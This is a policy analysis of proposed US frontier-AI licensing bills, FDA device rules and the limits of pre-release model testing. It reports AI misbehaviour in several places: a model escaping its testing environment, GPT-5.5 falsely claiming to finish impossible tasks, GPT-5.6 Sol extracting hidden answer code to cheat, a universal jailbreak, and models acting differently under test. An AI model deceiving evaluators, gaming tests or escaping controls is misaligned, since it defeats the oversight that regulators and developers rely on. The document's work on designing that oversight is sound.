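### A licence or an emergency order

All three bills would let the government stop a model, but they differ on what happens when nobody is sure whether the model is safe. A co-sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act noted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, that a leading AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment in July 2026. Suppose another system breaks out, its developer says it has fixed the fault, and testers can't yet tell whether the fix works.

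MONITOR would create a full licensing regime, under which a developer could not release a model until the regulator approved it. The developer would bear the burden of proof, as drug companies have since 1962. FRONTIER would let a developer release a model unless the Commerce Secretary issued an emergency order, which could suspend or restrict a company's training as well as its releases. This favours release when the evidence is incomplete, because an official would have to act on that evidence against a company that will object. The examiners at Silicon Valley Bank were in that position and delayed acting.

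SAFE falls in between, since a model would have to meet the standards and the Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Evaluators would also have seen the repair before the company's own staff began using the model. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the emergency power as "targeted" at models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

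Licensing is the stronger tool, but officials would have to apply it to every model, including the many that turn out to be harmless. Each delay does some harm, as critics of the FDA say of late drug approvals. Emergency orders impose almost no burden when there is no emergency. They make sense if dangerous models are rare and obvious, but licensing makes more sense if the danger is hard to see.

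The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, proposed in 2025, would bar developers from putting an advanced AI system on the market until it met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, would evaluate the systems. Its staff would try to provoke dangerous behaviour and examine each model's training data and weights. Companies that didn't comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

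Its sponsors presented the programme partly as research. The stated purpose of the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is to give Congress evidence on which to base future oversight. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing or a new agency. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* says the options for preventing or managing superintelligence include even nationalisation. MIRI, a research institute that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, welcomed this. The Senate sent the bill to committee on the day it was introduced.

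### Anthropic's aviation model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers to compare AI with aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each new design before airlines can fly it, relies on the manufacturer's engineers for much of the checking, and can ground every aircraft of a type after a crash. Aircraft resemble AI more closely than drugs do in one respect, because manufacturers keep modifying a design after the FAA first certifies it and need approval for major changes.

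The bill that Anthropic took to Congress was much weaker than that. Politico obtained the draft, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its report. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine each developer periodically, and would have to report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The developer could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result.

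Anthropic's draft would require the government to show that a model was about to cause a disaster, whereas the FAA requires an aircraft manufacturer to show that its design is safe. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

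Anthropic's draft and FRONTIER both use the figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion, which resemble those in California's law. They differ more in that FRONTIER's verifiers must earn a licence and can lose it, whereas Anthropic's evaluators only register. There is a reasonable case for a narrow blocking power, because a broad one would let officials hold up a company they dislike on vague grounds. But "imminent" is a poor test for a risk like theft of a model's weights, where the harm could come months later. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told critics it would revise the draft.

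### How long would it take?

The bills address how much time officials would have to examine a model and how soon after the law passed they could start.

A bill to create an AI Safety Board, which Senator Ted Cruz blocked in September 2026, would have given the board access to a model for 45 days. Trump's voluntary order of June allowed at most 30 days. Even 45 days is short by the standards of drug regulation, where the FDA can take longer than that just to accept an application for review. Resident evaluators, as in SAFE, would make the length of the final review less important, because they could start testing during training and would know the company's records before the release date was set.

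Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. FRONTIER's July timetable was faster, with the main rules due within 180 days and the first safety plans and audits within a year. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill gave the Energy Department 90 days to set up its programme.

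If a president signed SAFE and FRONTIER on 1 March 2027, FRONTIER's rules would be due at the end of August 2027, and its first audits by March 2028. Most of SAFE would begin in September 2028. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some people think AI could be training its own more powerful successors by summer 2027. If that happened, only the emergency power would be in force then.

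Eighteen months isn't very slow for a regulator that has to hire staff, publish draft standards and answer comments on them. FRONTIER looks faster partly because the government wouldn't have to write a safety standard or do the testing. SAFE's sponsors could still make some duties take effect sooner. Companies could report incidents and list their models for the regulator within weeks, since neither depends on new science. FRONTIER's July text gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, and sets up a public register of large developers.

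### States as a second regulator

A federal law can set a minimum that states may exceed, or replace state rules altogether. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have overridden for three years any state laws on developing AI models, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In exchange, large developers would have had to write risk plans and report incidents, but the federal standards would have been voluntary.

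In September, Senate negotiators proposed a tougher deal that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, while still overriding state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By December the leading bills had dropped the override, and Jacobs describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling".

Leaving states free to set stricter rules matters most if the federal agency turns out to be weak. In November California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, which would partly overlap with SAFE. However, a developer might have to satisfy several regulators at once, and they could disagree about the same model. Supporters of the original FRONTIER Act wanted to avoid that patchwork. Letting states rely on the federal evaluators' results would remove some of the duplication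 while still allowing them to be stricter.

### Designs from outside Congress

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed the fullest early design modelled on the FDA in *Safe before sale* (2023). It recommended checks throughout a model's life, with approval required at set points and the burden of proof on the developer. The regulator would examine the safety evidence itself, with help from outside evaluators, and would charge the industry fees to pay for the work. It would also monitor models after release. The 2026 bills split up these ideas, with MONITOR requiring approval and SAFE having officials examine the evidence directly.

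Other designs give industry a larger role. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for frontier AI, and Google has its own version. Such a body could draw on the people who know the models best, and it could revise a test far more quickly than a department that has to consult the public on each new rule. But standards alone don't stop a release. A law, a contract or an insurer has to make companies follow them, because the companies that most need the standards have the most reason to stay out.

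A Treasury plan would supply that compulsion by placing an AI regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC has experience supervising a private regulator because it already oversees FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation. But it has much less experience judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and it lacks testers like those the Commerce Department has at CAISI, so it would depend heavily on the AI regulator it was supposed to supervise.

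Sunstein wants a commission of about five people, while FRONTIER would have a single Under Secretary, appointed by the Commerce Secretary. Five people with staggered terms would be less likely to reverse their policy after one new appointment, and their disagreements would become public. They would also be slower in an emergency, but the commission could let its chair issue an order that lapses after a short period, perhaps two weeks, unless a majority confirms it.

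At the other extreme, Senator Sanders' bill would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A department would have more money and standing than an office inside the Commerce Department, which mainly works to help American companies grow. But the president could fire its secretary, like any other Cabinet member, over a single decision. The department would also have less to decide, because the bill itself would ban superintelligence.

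### The bodies that already exist

CAISI tests models for the US government, but it can't order a company to hand one over, fix a fault or delay a release. It had no statute of its own when the House draft appeared in June 2026. The draft would have established it in law, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, but would only have let it write voluntary standards. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) used a new name for the body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and reported that the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office.

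The UK AI Security Institute is in a similar legal position. It has a large technical staff and has tested leading models before release, but only with the developers' agreement. It can warn ministers and publish its findings, but it has no legal power of its own to respond if a developer refuses access or ignores a warning.

Voluntary access works to some extent because companies get free advice from people who know about weapons and hacking, and because cooperating helps them argue that they don't need stricter laws. But these reasons are weakest when a test is likely to go badly or a competitor is about to launch, which is also when the test matters most.

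The EU AI Office has much stronger powers. It belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the parts of the AI Act that cover general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American bills' threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

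The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Officials would normally ask for documents first. If those were not enough, the AI Office could evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do it, and could demand access to the source code. The Commission could then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. FRONTIER's penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), so a single violation lasting a year would cost at most $365 million.

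Even so, a developer that has done its own tests and paperwork can release a model in Europe without a licence or any other approval, and officials may start to examine it only once customers are using it. A withdrawal order would also apply only to the European market, so the company could keep selling the model in the United States, where no agency yet has a comparable power to stop it.

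## What would be licensed when a model keeps changing?

An official who wants to stop the sale of an AI model has to say which model the order covers. This is easy with a drug like Gleevec, which still contains the molecule the FDA approved even if the company changes the dose or the factory. But an AI developer may retrain a model every few weeks, connect it to a search engine or a bank account, and build it into other software. Customers then adapt it further for their own work.

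Carpenter and Ezell put an identifiable regulated unit first among the conditions that drug approval depends on. They point out that the law helps create this unit through categories such as the "investigational new drug". Congress could also define a unit for AI, but it would have to choose what to include. The weights alone would be a poor choice, because the same weights can be used in a chatbot or in an agent that runs unattended for a day with access to a company's servers.

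### Evidence from different versions

The FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. Carpenter and Ezell warn that this gets harder as AI systems become more varied.

Suppose a developer has closely watched 10,000 sessions with a model and seen no serious incident. By a standard rule of thumb, one can be 95 per cent confident after n trials without an event that the true rate is below 3/n. If every session used the same version, the rate is probably below 1 in 3,300. But if the developer updated the model nine times during those sessions, only about 1,000 of them used the current version, which is enough to rule out only rates above about 1 in 330.

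The developer could pool all ten versions anyway, but that might hide a real change. Suppose the first nine versions never cause an incident and the tenth causes one in every 500 sessions. Its 1,000 sessions would produce about two incidents. The pooled rate would then be about 1 in 5,000 sessions, a tenth of the true rate for the version people are using.

Regulators have the same difficulty when testers find a flaw, because they need to know which other versions share it, including those that customers have altered.

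### Clearance by similarity

The FDA has dealt with changing products for decades because it regulates medical software. Most of that software reaches the American market without anything like the three phases of drug trials. Under the 510(k) procedure, the maker compares its device with one already on the market, known as the predicate. The FDA clears the new device if it has the same intended use and its technology doesn't raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

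Makers also use the procedure for updates. They need a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its purpose. The maker initially judges whether a change meets either threshold.

FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reports that 1,195 of the 1,247 AI-enabled devices on an earlier version of the FDA's list, or 96 per cent, had come through the 510(k) pathway. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the list had grown to 1,614 devices by September 2026, up from 1,451 a year before.

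The procedure is quick partly because it requires little new evidence. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and medical journals for every AI device cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Three had been tested on patient outcomes such as death or hospital readmission. Lunde blames this partly on the reliance on predicates, and also on causes such as poor financial incentives and the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals.

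The other devices may still have been tested. A company can check software that reads X-rays against thousands of stored images without registering a trial, and a tool that just sharpens a scan may not need a study of deaths. But if the predicate never had an outcome study, a new device that only has to resemble it won't need one either, and that evidence can stay missing through generations of products.

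Recalls are limited evidence of how the devices perform in use. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a software vendor's guide, cites a review of 691 devices in which 5.8 per cent (about 40) had been recalled, mostly over software problems. The rate is hard to judge because a recall happens only after somebody notices a fault.

Similarity is a worse guide for frontier models than for X-ray software. Developers build each new model to do things that earlier ones couldn't, and an agency most needs to examine those new abilities. A similarity rule could still work for minor updates if the agency decided what counts as similar.

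### The attempt to approve companies

In July 2017 the FDA began a pilot programme, Pre-Cert, to test whether it could examine a company more and each of its products less. An FDA official said the aim was to "replace an episodic oversight model with one that's more continuous", according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

A company would first undergo an "excellence appraisal" of how it designed, tested and maintained software. The FDA would then decide whether a given product needed a review before sale, and if so would carry out a shortened one. After launch, the company would monitor how the product performed in real use.

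The FDA included only nine companies because federal law generally requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it demands the same information from ten or more people or firms.

*The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (FDA, 2022) describes two ways the staff tested the idea. They reviewed past applications to see whether an appraisal could have replaced some of the paperwork. They also planned to take new applications, assemble a "mock" file for each from the appraisal and the shortened review, and compare the result with the ordinary decision. The mock files never affected whether a product reached the market.

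Some of what the FDA's staff learned was encouraging. Visits and company data gave them a better picture of how the companies worked than written procedures did. They collected 250 measures that companies used to track their software and sorted them into nine categories, including complaints, defects, security and "rollbacks", in which a company withdraws an update and restores the previous version. Much of this information applied to all of a company's products, so the FDA wouldn't need to request it separately for each one.

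But the early appraisals had no fixed criteria, and their results were too vague to support a decision. Brief summaries raised more questions than they answered, and reviewers preferred either a simple statement that the company had passed or a full report.

Existing law also constrained the pilot. The FDA couldn't make participants submit anything that statutes didn't already require. It had limited the formal trial to De Novo applications, a route for low- and moderate-risk devices that have no predicate, and found few suitable products. Any special rules it wrote for a participant's device would also have applied to later devices of the same type, including those from companies outside the pilot.

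The FDA closed the programme in September 2022, saying that it needed new legislation. Congress could solve the legal problems, but the FDA also concluded that appraising a company couldn't replace specific checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, a finding that would matter under any statute. It also wasn't yet ready to say which low-risk devices could go without further review.

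The nine companies had volunteered and made medical software with fairly narrow purposes, yet the FDA still wanted to look at their products. That is a warning for anyone who wants to license AI developers and then trust them with their models.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Congress gave the FDA a different tool in December 2022, the predetermined change control plan. In the plan, a device maker describes the updates it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with its device, the maker can release those updates without applying again.

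The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists each planned change. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it against pass marks fixed beforehand, and deliver the update. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts, and Healthcare Dive reports that the agency has authorised plans through all three of its main routes for devices.

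One hypothetical example in the guidance is software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. Under its plan, the maker can retrain the software to reduce false alarms and release the new version if it still detects nearly as many real emergencies, within a margin agreed in advance.

In another version of the story, the maker finds that the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins. Nobody planned for this ability and the plan's tests don't cover it, so the maker has to apply again before advertising it.

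Another example is software that examines photographs of skin. Its plan lets the maker add new smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard. A thermal camera or a version for patients to use without a doctor would need a new application. Makers must also follow the agreed method. If a company makes a planned change but measures the results against a different reference standard, it has to go back to the FDA.

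The rules also limit gradual drift. If each update were compared only with the one before, and each were up to 10 per cent riskier than the last, the product could be more than twice as risky as the original after eight updates. When a new device is reviewed against an existing one that has a change plan, known as its predicate, the FDA requires a comparison with the version it originally authorised, before any changes under the plan. This only slows the drift, because an updated version can become a predicate once it has passed its own new review.

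### One model and four updates

Suppose an agency licenses a frontier model as an assistant for programmers and office workers. The model has no internet access and can work for an hour before a person must check on it. A separate program filters its conversations. In tests, the filter blocks 98 per cent of dangerous biology questions and 6 per cent of harmless ones.

Over the next year, the developer fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of programming tasks. It then gives the model web access, lets it work alone for 24 hours, and loosens the filter because biologists have complained. The table shows how three kinds of rule might treat these updates.

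| Update | Review of each version | Similarity rule | Change plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Full review | Short comparison with the approved model | No review if the model passes the agreed tests |
| Web access | Full review, if tools count as part of the version | Full review, because it creates new dangers | No review for reading a fixed list of sites; full review for open browsing |
| 24 hours alone | Full review, if permissions count | Open to argument | No review for small planned steps; full review for a jump to 24 hours |
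| Looser filter | Full review, if safeguards count | Full review, if safeguards count | No review if the filter still blocks nearly as many dangerous questions |

If "version" means only the weights, reviewing each version would catch the fine-tuning, probably the least worrying of the four, and miss the rest. If it means the whole product, the agency would see everything but might be overwhelmed. A developer that issues an update every two weeks would have three more waiting before officials finished a 45-day review of the first. Some updates would be repairs, such as a fix for a newly discovered trick for getting past the filter, and those shouldn't have to wait. The agency could let developers tighten a safeguard at once and report it afterwards.

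The similarity rule handles web access sensibly, because web pages can contain hidden instructions that a model may follow, which was not a danger when the model was offline. The rule works less well for the longer working time, since the developer could say that the model is doing the same work for longer. But if the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each hour of doing something seriously harmful without permission, the chance over 24 hours is about 2.4 per cent. It could be higher if early mistakes lead to worse ones and nobody is there to correct them.

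A change plan could raise the limit in stages, for example from one hour to two and then to four, each time after a set number of sessions with few enough incidents. The filter could have a rule like the one for the hospital alarm. The plan might allow a new filter that blocks only 2 per cent of harmless questions and still stops 97.5 per cent of dangerous ones, but if it stopped only 90 per cent of the dangerous ones, the developer would have to apply again.

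The plan would also need a rule for unexpected abilities. If the fine-tuned model turned out to be much better at hacking, the developer should have to stop and tell the agency, even if the model had passed every required test. The FDA's example of the alarm that learned to predict emergencies is milder, because the maker needs permission to advertise the new ability. With a frontier model, users could find and exploit the ability even if the developer didn't advertise it.

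Updates can also be more dangerous together than separately. A model that can browse the web for 24 hours with a weaker filter might assemble information it couldn't have found in an hour offline. The developer should therefore test the complete product as customers will use it and compare it with the version the agency approved.

Of the three rules, a change plan suits this developer best, because it lets routine work continue and reserves the officials' time for larger changes. But the hospital alarm has only one function, which its maker can test by counting missed emergencies and false alarms. An AI plan would need equally clear pass marks for hacking or biological weapons, and those are much harder to write. Someone would also have to check that the developer had followed the plan, which resident evaluators could do from its records.

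Software is easier to recall than drugs. The FDA needed nearly all its field staff to track down bottles of Elixir Sulfanilamide, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own servers can restore last week's version within hours. The FDA's guidance suggests that makers consider when they would restore an earlier version, and an AI change plan could make this compulsory after certain incidents.

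### What should trigger a review?

The agency also needs a rule for which models the system covers. The usual choice is training compute, which is practical because developers can estimate it before training and data centre owners can help verify it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, would require permission before any training run above a large compute threshold. It acknowledges that the threshold might also cover safe models.

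The compute threshold can also miss dangerous models as training methods improve, or when a company trains a small model to imitate a large one. Compute is an even worse guide to the danger of updates. Fine-tuning that strips out a model's safeguards might take 10²² operations, which is 0.01 per cent of a 10²⁶ training run, and giving a model web access takes no training.

Measured capability is closer to what officials care about. An agency could require a review whenever a model passes a certain score on tests of hacking or biology, however cheaply the developer trained it. But nobody knows whether the rule applies until someone has tested the model properly. Scores also depend on the tools a model has and how hard the testers try, so a developer that tests half-heartedly may stay below the threshold. *Certified Safe* would have developers forecast a model's progress before training and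 suggests checking its capability at intervals during the run. A model far ahead of its forecast would deserve a closer look even if it hadn't reached the threshold.

Company size is the easiest licensing trigger to check, and it spares small firms the cost of complying. But size doesn't determine how dangerous a company's products are. The rule would cover a large company's harmless spelling checker and exempt a small company even if it turned somebody else's model into an effective hacking tool.

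A sensible statute would use these triggers for different purposes. Compute or spending could determine which developers must register and run tests, and the test results could determine which models need approval. A list of important changes, such as new tools, longer unsupervised work or weaker safeguards, could then determine when a developer must return to the agency. Company size might affect the fees, but a small firm with a dangerous model should still need approval.

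### The model, the use or the developer

An agency could avoid the problem of changing models by licensing particular uses, such as reading X-rays or driving a car. The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style review works best at this level, because officials can ask whether a product does its job safely. With a general model, they would have to anticipate every possible harm. For general models, the institute prefers to borrow from financial regulation, with compulsory documentation so that people can evaluate the products built on them.

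Licensing each use of a model works well for honest companies with a specific product to sell, but someone planning an attack won't apply for a licence. Carpenter and Ezell add that the companies deploying a model often know less about it than its developer, and may lack the staff and access to test it thoroughly. If ten thousand businesses use the same model, each might have to investigate the same underlying fault.

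The FDA's experience also suggests that general models don't fit easily into a system based on uses. As of September 2026 it had authorised no device that uses generative AI or a large language model, according to Mesko. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how it should assess such devices before and after sale. Meanwhile, people can ask an ordinary chatbot about their symptoms. Whether a product is legally a medical device depends largely on its intended use, so a company that sells its chatbot as a general assistant may never need the FDA's permission.

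Licensing the developer would cover things that product reviews don't, such as the security of the weights and the models a company uses only internally. It would also work however often the models change. But a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, which is why Pre-Cert's findings are evidence against relying on a company licence alone. Withdrawing the licence would also be too drastic a response to one bad update.

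If the agency licenses the model, a single review can protect everybody who builds on it, and the agency can refuse one model without closing the company. But officials must keep deciding when a model has changed enough to count as a different one, and a change plan makes that manageable only if they can foresee most of the changes.

The best arrangement is probably a licence for the developer, approval for each major model, and a change plan for later updates. Existing regulators would still decide whether an AI product is fit for medicine or aviation. The FDA reached a similar view after its Pre-Cert pilot. It suggested appraising companies regardless of their devices' risk, then limiting product reviews mainly to what an appraisal can't reveal, such as cybersecurity and clinical performance.

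The approval should identify the model's weights and list what the model may do. It would specify the tools the model may use, how long it may run unsupervised, which filters must stay on, and what changes customers may make on the developer's servers. A customer that wanted to go beyond these limits would need the developer to apply for approval, or would have to take on the developer's duties itself. If officials found a problem with a hosted model's web browsing, they could suspend that permission and leave the rest of the product on sale. Altered copies of open-weight models are harder to control because people can run them without the developer's servers.

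## Can tests before release show that a model is safe enough?

An approval that restricts a model's tools and working hours still needs evidence that the model is safe within those limits. Drug regulators get most of their evidence from trials. The evidence for a frontier model comes mainly from pre-release evaluations, which test its capabilities and safeguards before the developer offers it to users. Both kinds of test count how often something goes wrong, but model evaluations lack most of the features that make the count informative in a drug trial.

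| | Drug trial | Model evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Harms to look for | Mostly known, such as liver damage | Partly guesswork, and some have never happened |
| Who takes part | Patients with a particular disease | Testers standing in for every possible user, including criminals |
| Dose | A fixed amount on a fixed schedule | Any amount of computing, with any tools |
| Control group | Similar patients on a placebo or an older drug | An earlier model, or people working without one |
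| Endpoint | Survival, or a measure that predicts it | Success on a test task |
| Sample | Up to about 3,000 people | Many runs, but often of only a few tasks |

Carpenter and Ezell use liver damage as an example of a known harm. Many drugs strain the liver, so researchers have standard ways to measure the damage and a good idea of how often it leads to a transplant or death. Nobody has comparable records for attacks carried out with AI.

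The tests of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, illustrate several of the other differences. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's hacking skills before release. In one test, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. GPT-5.5 succeeded in one of ten attempts, while GPT-5.4, the closest equivalent to a control group, never did.

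One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. More attempts would narrow that range, but only for this network, much as giving one patient a drug a thousand times would reveal little about other patients.

AISI also set an arbitrary cap of 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) on each attempt, and performance was still improving at the cap. A hacker with enough money can buy more tokens, whereas doctors control how much of a drug a patient gets.

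The test used a simulated attack as a stand-in for real harm. AISI judged that the model might be able to attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them, but the simulation lacked defensive tools that many real networks have. The FDA also accepts stand-ins, as it did for Gleevec, but there is much less evidence on how well simulated break-ins predict real ones than there is for the stand-ins used in drug trials.

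AI testers have one big advantage over doctors: they can do things to a model that no doctor could do to a patient. They can ask it for help with an attack, restart it and ask again in different words. The developer can also supply a version that seldom refuses, as OpenAI did for both AISI and CAISI. Testing that version shows roughly what the model could do for somebody who got past its safeguards.

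### Odds that nobody knows

Carpenter and Ezell borrow a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 between risk and what economists call Knightian uncertainty. An insurer faces risk when it doesn't know which houses will burn down next year but can use past fires to estimate how many will. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible events but have no past records or other sound basis for assigning probabilities to them.

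Drug regulators mostly deal with risk, meaning harms whose probability can be estimated. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that this is possible for many of the harms from frontier AI, because people use models in settings too complicated to predict and more capable models may cause harm in new ways. They also describe a worse problem, which the economists John Kay and Mervyn King call radical uncertainty, where people can't even list what might happen. Regulators may then assume that nothing much worse than past disasters can occur.

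Some AI risks are ordinary ones that developers already measure. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took a large set of recent conversations with an earlier model, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and used software to label the results. It estimated that about 0.056 per cent of replies, or one in 1,800, might break its rules on harassment without any other safeguards. OpenAI warns that such estimates can be noticeably biased. Still, an agency could set a limit on a figure like this and check whether a company met it.

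No such set of past cases exists for models that help somebody release a pathogen, so the probability of safety in the approval rule is an expert's opinion written as a number. If one expert puts the danger at 1 per cent and another at 10 per cent, there may be no test that can show before release which of them is right. Carpenter and Ezell also caution against the opposite mistake of imposing the strictest possible rule just because somebody can imagine the end of the world. They say officials should consider how people would respond to a disaster as it unfolded.

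### Three thousand clean trials

Suppose testers give a model 3,000 tasks and it never does anything harmful. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰

This equals 5 per cent when r is about one in 1,000. The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the model fails less often than that. But if people use the model a million times a day, a rate just below one in 1,000 would still mean almost 1,000 failures a day.

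To bring the limit down to one failure a day, testers would need about 3 million clean trials, and to bring it down to one a year, more than a billion. Phase III drug trials have the same statistical limitation, but drug companies don't start a million new patients on a drug every day.

Most failures would probably be minor. If only one in 1,000 did serious harm, the upper limit would be one serious failure a day. But testers who have seen no failures cannot estimate what share of them would be serious.

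The calculation also assumes that the 3,000 tasks are a fair sample of how people will use the model. This is reasonable for accidents if the developer draws the tasks from real conversations, but badly wrong for attackers, who look for the rare input that works and then use it repeatedly.

AISI found an input of this kind for GPT-5.5, a universal jailbreak, which is a method of getting past a model's safeguards that works on nearly any question. According to OpenAI, experts took six hours to develop it, and it worked on every malicious hacking request the company had supplied for the test. A model could refuse thousands of ordinary dangerous requests and still have a weakness like this. If somebody published the method, the failure rate among people who used it would be close to 100 per cent.

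A more useful measure of a model's safety against attackers is how much effort a successful attack takes. An agency could require that skilled testers fail to find a universal jailbreak in, say, 500 hours of work. Even this wouldn't be very reassuring for a popular model, because 1,000 hobbyists who each spent one three-hour evening on it after release would put in six times as much work as the official testers.

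Models can also behave differently in a test from how they behave in ordinary use.

### When half the unsafe models pass

In the earlier approval example, half of the 1,000 products were safe, and each unsafe one did four times as much harm as a safe one did good. The regulator therefore required at least an 80 per cent chance that a product was safe, and the chance for a product that passed the test was well above that.

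Now suppose the products are AI models and the test is weaker. It still passes 90 per cent of the safe ones, but it also passes half of the unsafe ones instead of a tenth. That means 450 safe models and 250 unsafe ones pass, and the chance that a passing model is safe is

450 / (450 + 250) ≈ 64 per cent

Passing the test raises the probability that a model is safe from 50 per cent to only 64 per cent, so the regulator should refuse even the models that pass. Approving them would add 450 from the safe models and subtract 1,000 from the unsafe ones, for a net loss of 550, which is worse than refusing every model without testing any.

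A veto is therefore only as useful as the tests behind it. With this test, a regulator that keeps its 80 per cent bar in effect bans frontier models. If it instead approves every model that passes, it lowers the bar to 64 per cent, which would be justified only if an unsafe model did less than twice as much harm as a safe one does good. To reach 80 per cent, it would need a test that at most 22.5 per cent of unsafe models pass.

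If the results were independent, three passes in a row on the weak test would raise the probability that the model is safe to about 85 per cent. But if the first team of testers missed a danger because nobody had thought of it, the second and third teams will probably miss it too. The agency would do better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as attacks on the model and records of how the company's own staff have used it.

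Carpenter and Ezell regard the difficulty of showing before release that a model is safe as perhaps the most important obstacle to approval regulation for AI. Drug approval relies on large samples and well-defined risks, and AI evaluation doesn't have either yet. They expect AI tests to improve, as drug trials did over many decades.

### What outside evaluators managed in 2025 and 2026

Tests are better at finding faults than at showing that there are none, and outside evaluators have found many. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, found that GPT-5.5 lied about having completed an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of trials, up from 7 per cent for GPT-5.4. AISI's six hours of work on the jailbreak were also useful, because OpenAI made several changes to its safeguards afterwards.

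AISI then tried to check whether the changes worked, but couldn't because the version OpenAI supplied was wrongly configured. OpenAI released the model anyway. OpenAI says other outside testers had run their own campaigns, and that the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had confirmed. That is good evidence that those attacks no longer worked, but weaker evidence that another six hours of testing wouldn't turn up a new one. An agency with a veto could have held up the release until it received a correctly configured version, and the delay would probably have been short.

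METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025 (METR, *November 2025 Progress Report*, 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

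It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. That may well be right, but an agency would have been relying on the developer's own figures and assuming that the model fit the trend, when a break from the trend is one of the main things it would want to detect.

METR disclosed that its published account of the evaluation needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff, who could have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to treat such an evaluation as robust formal oversight.

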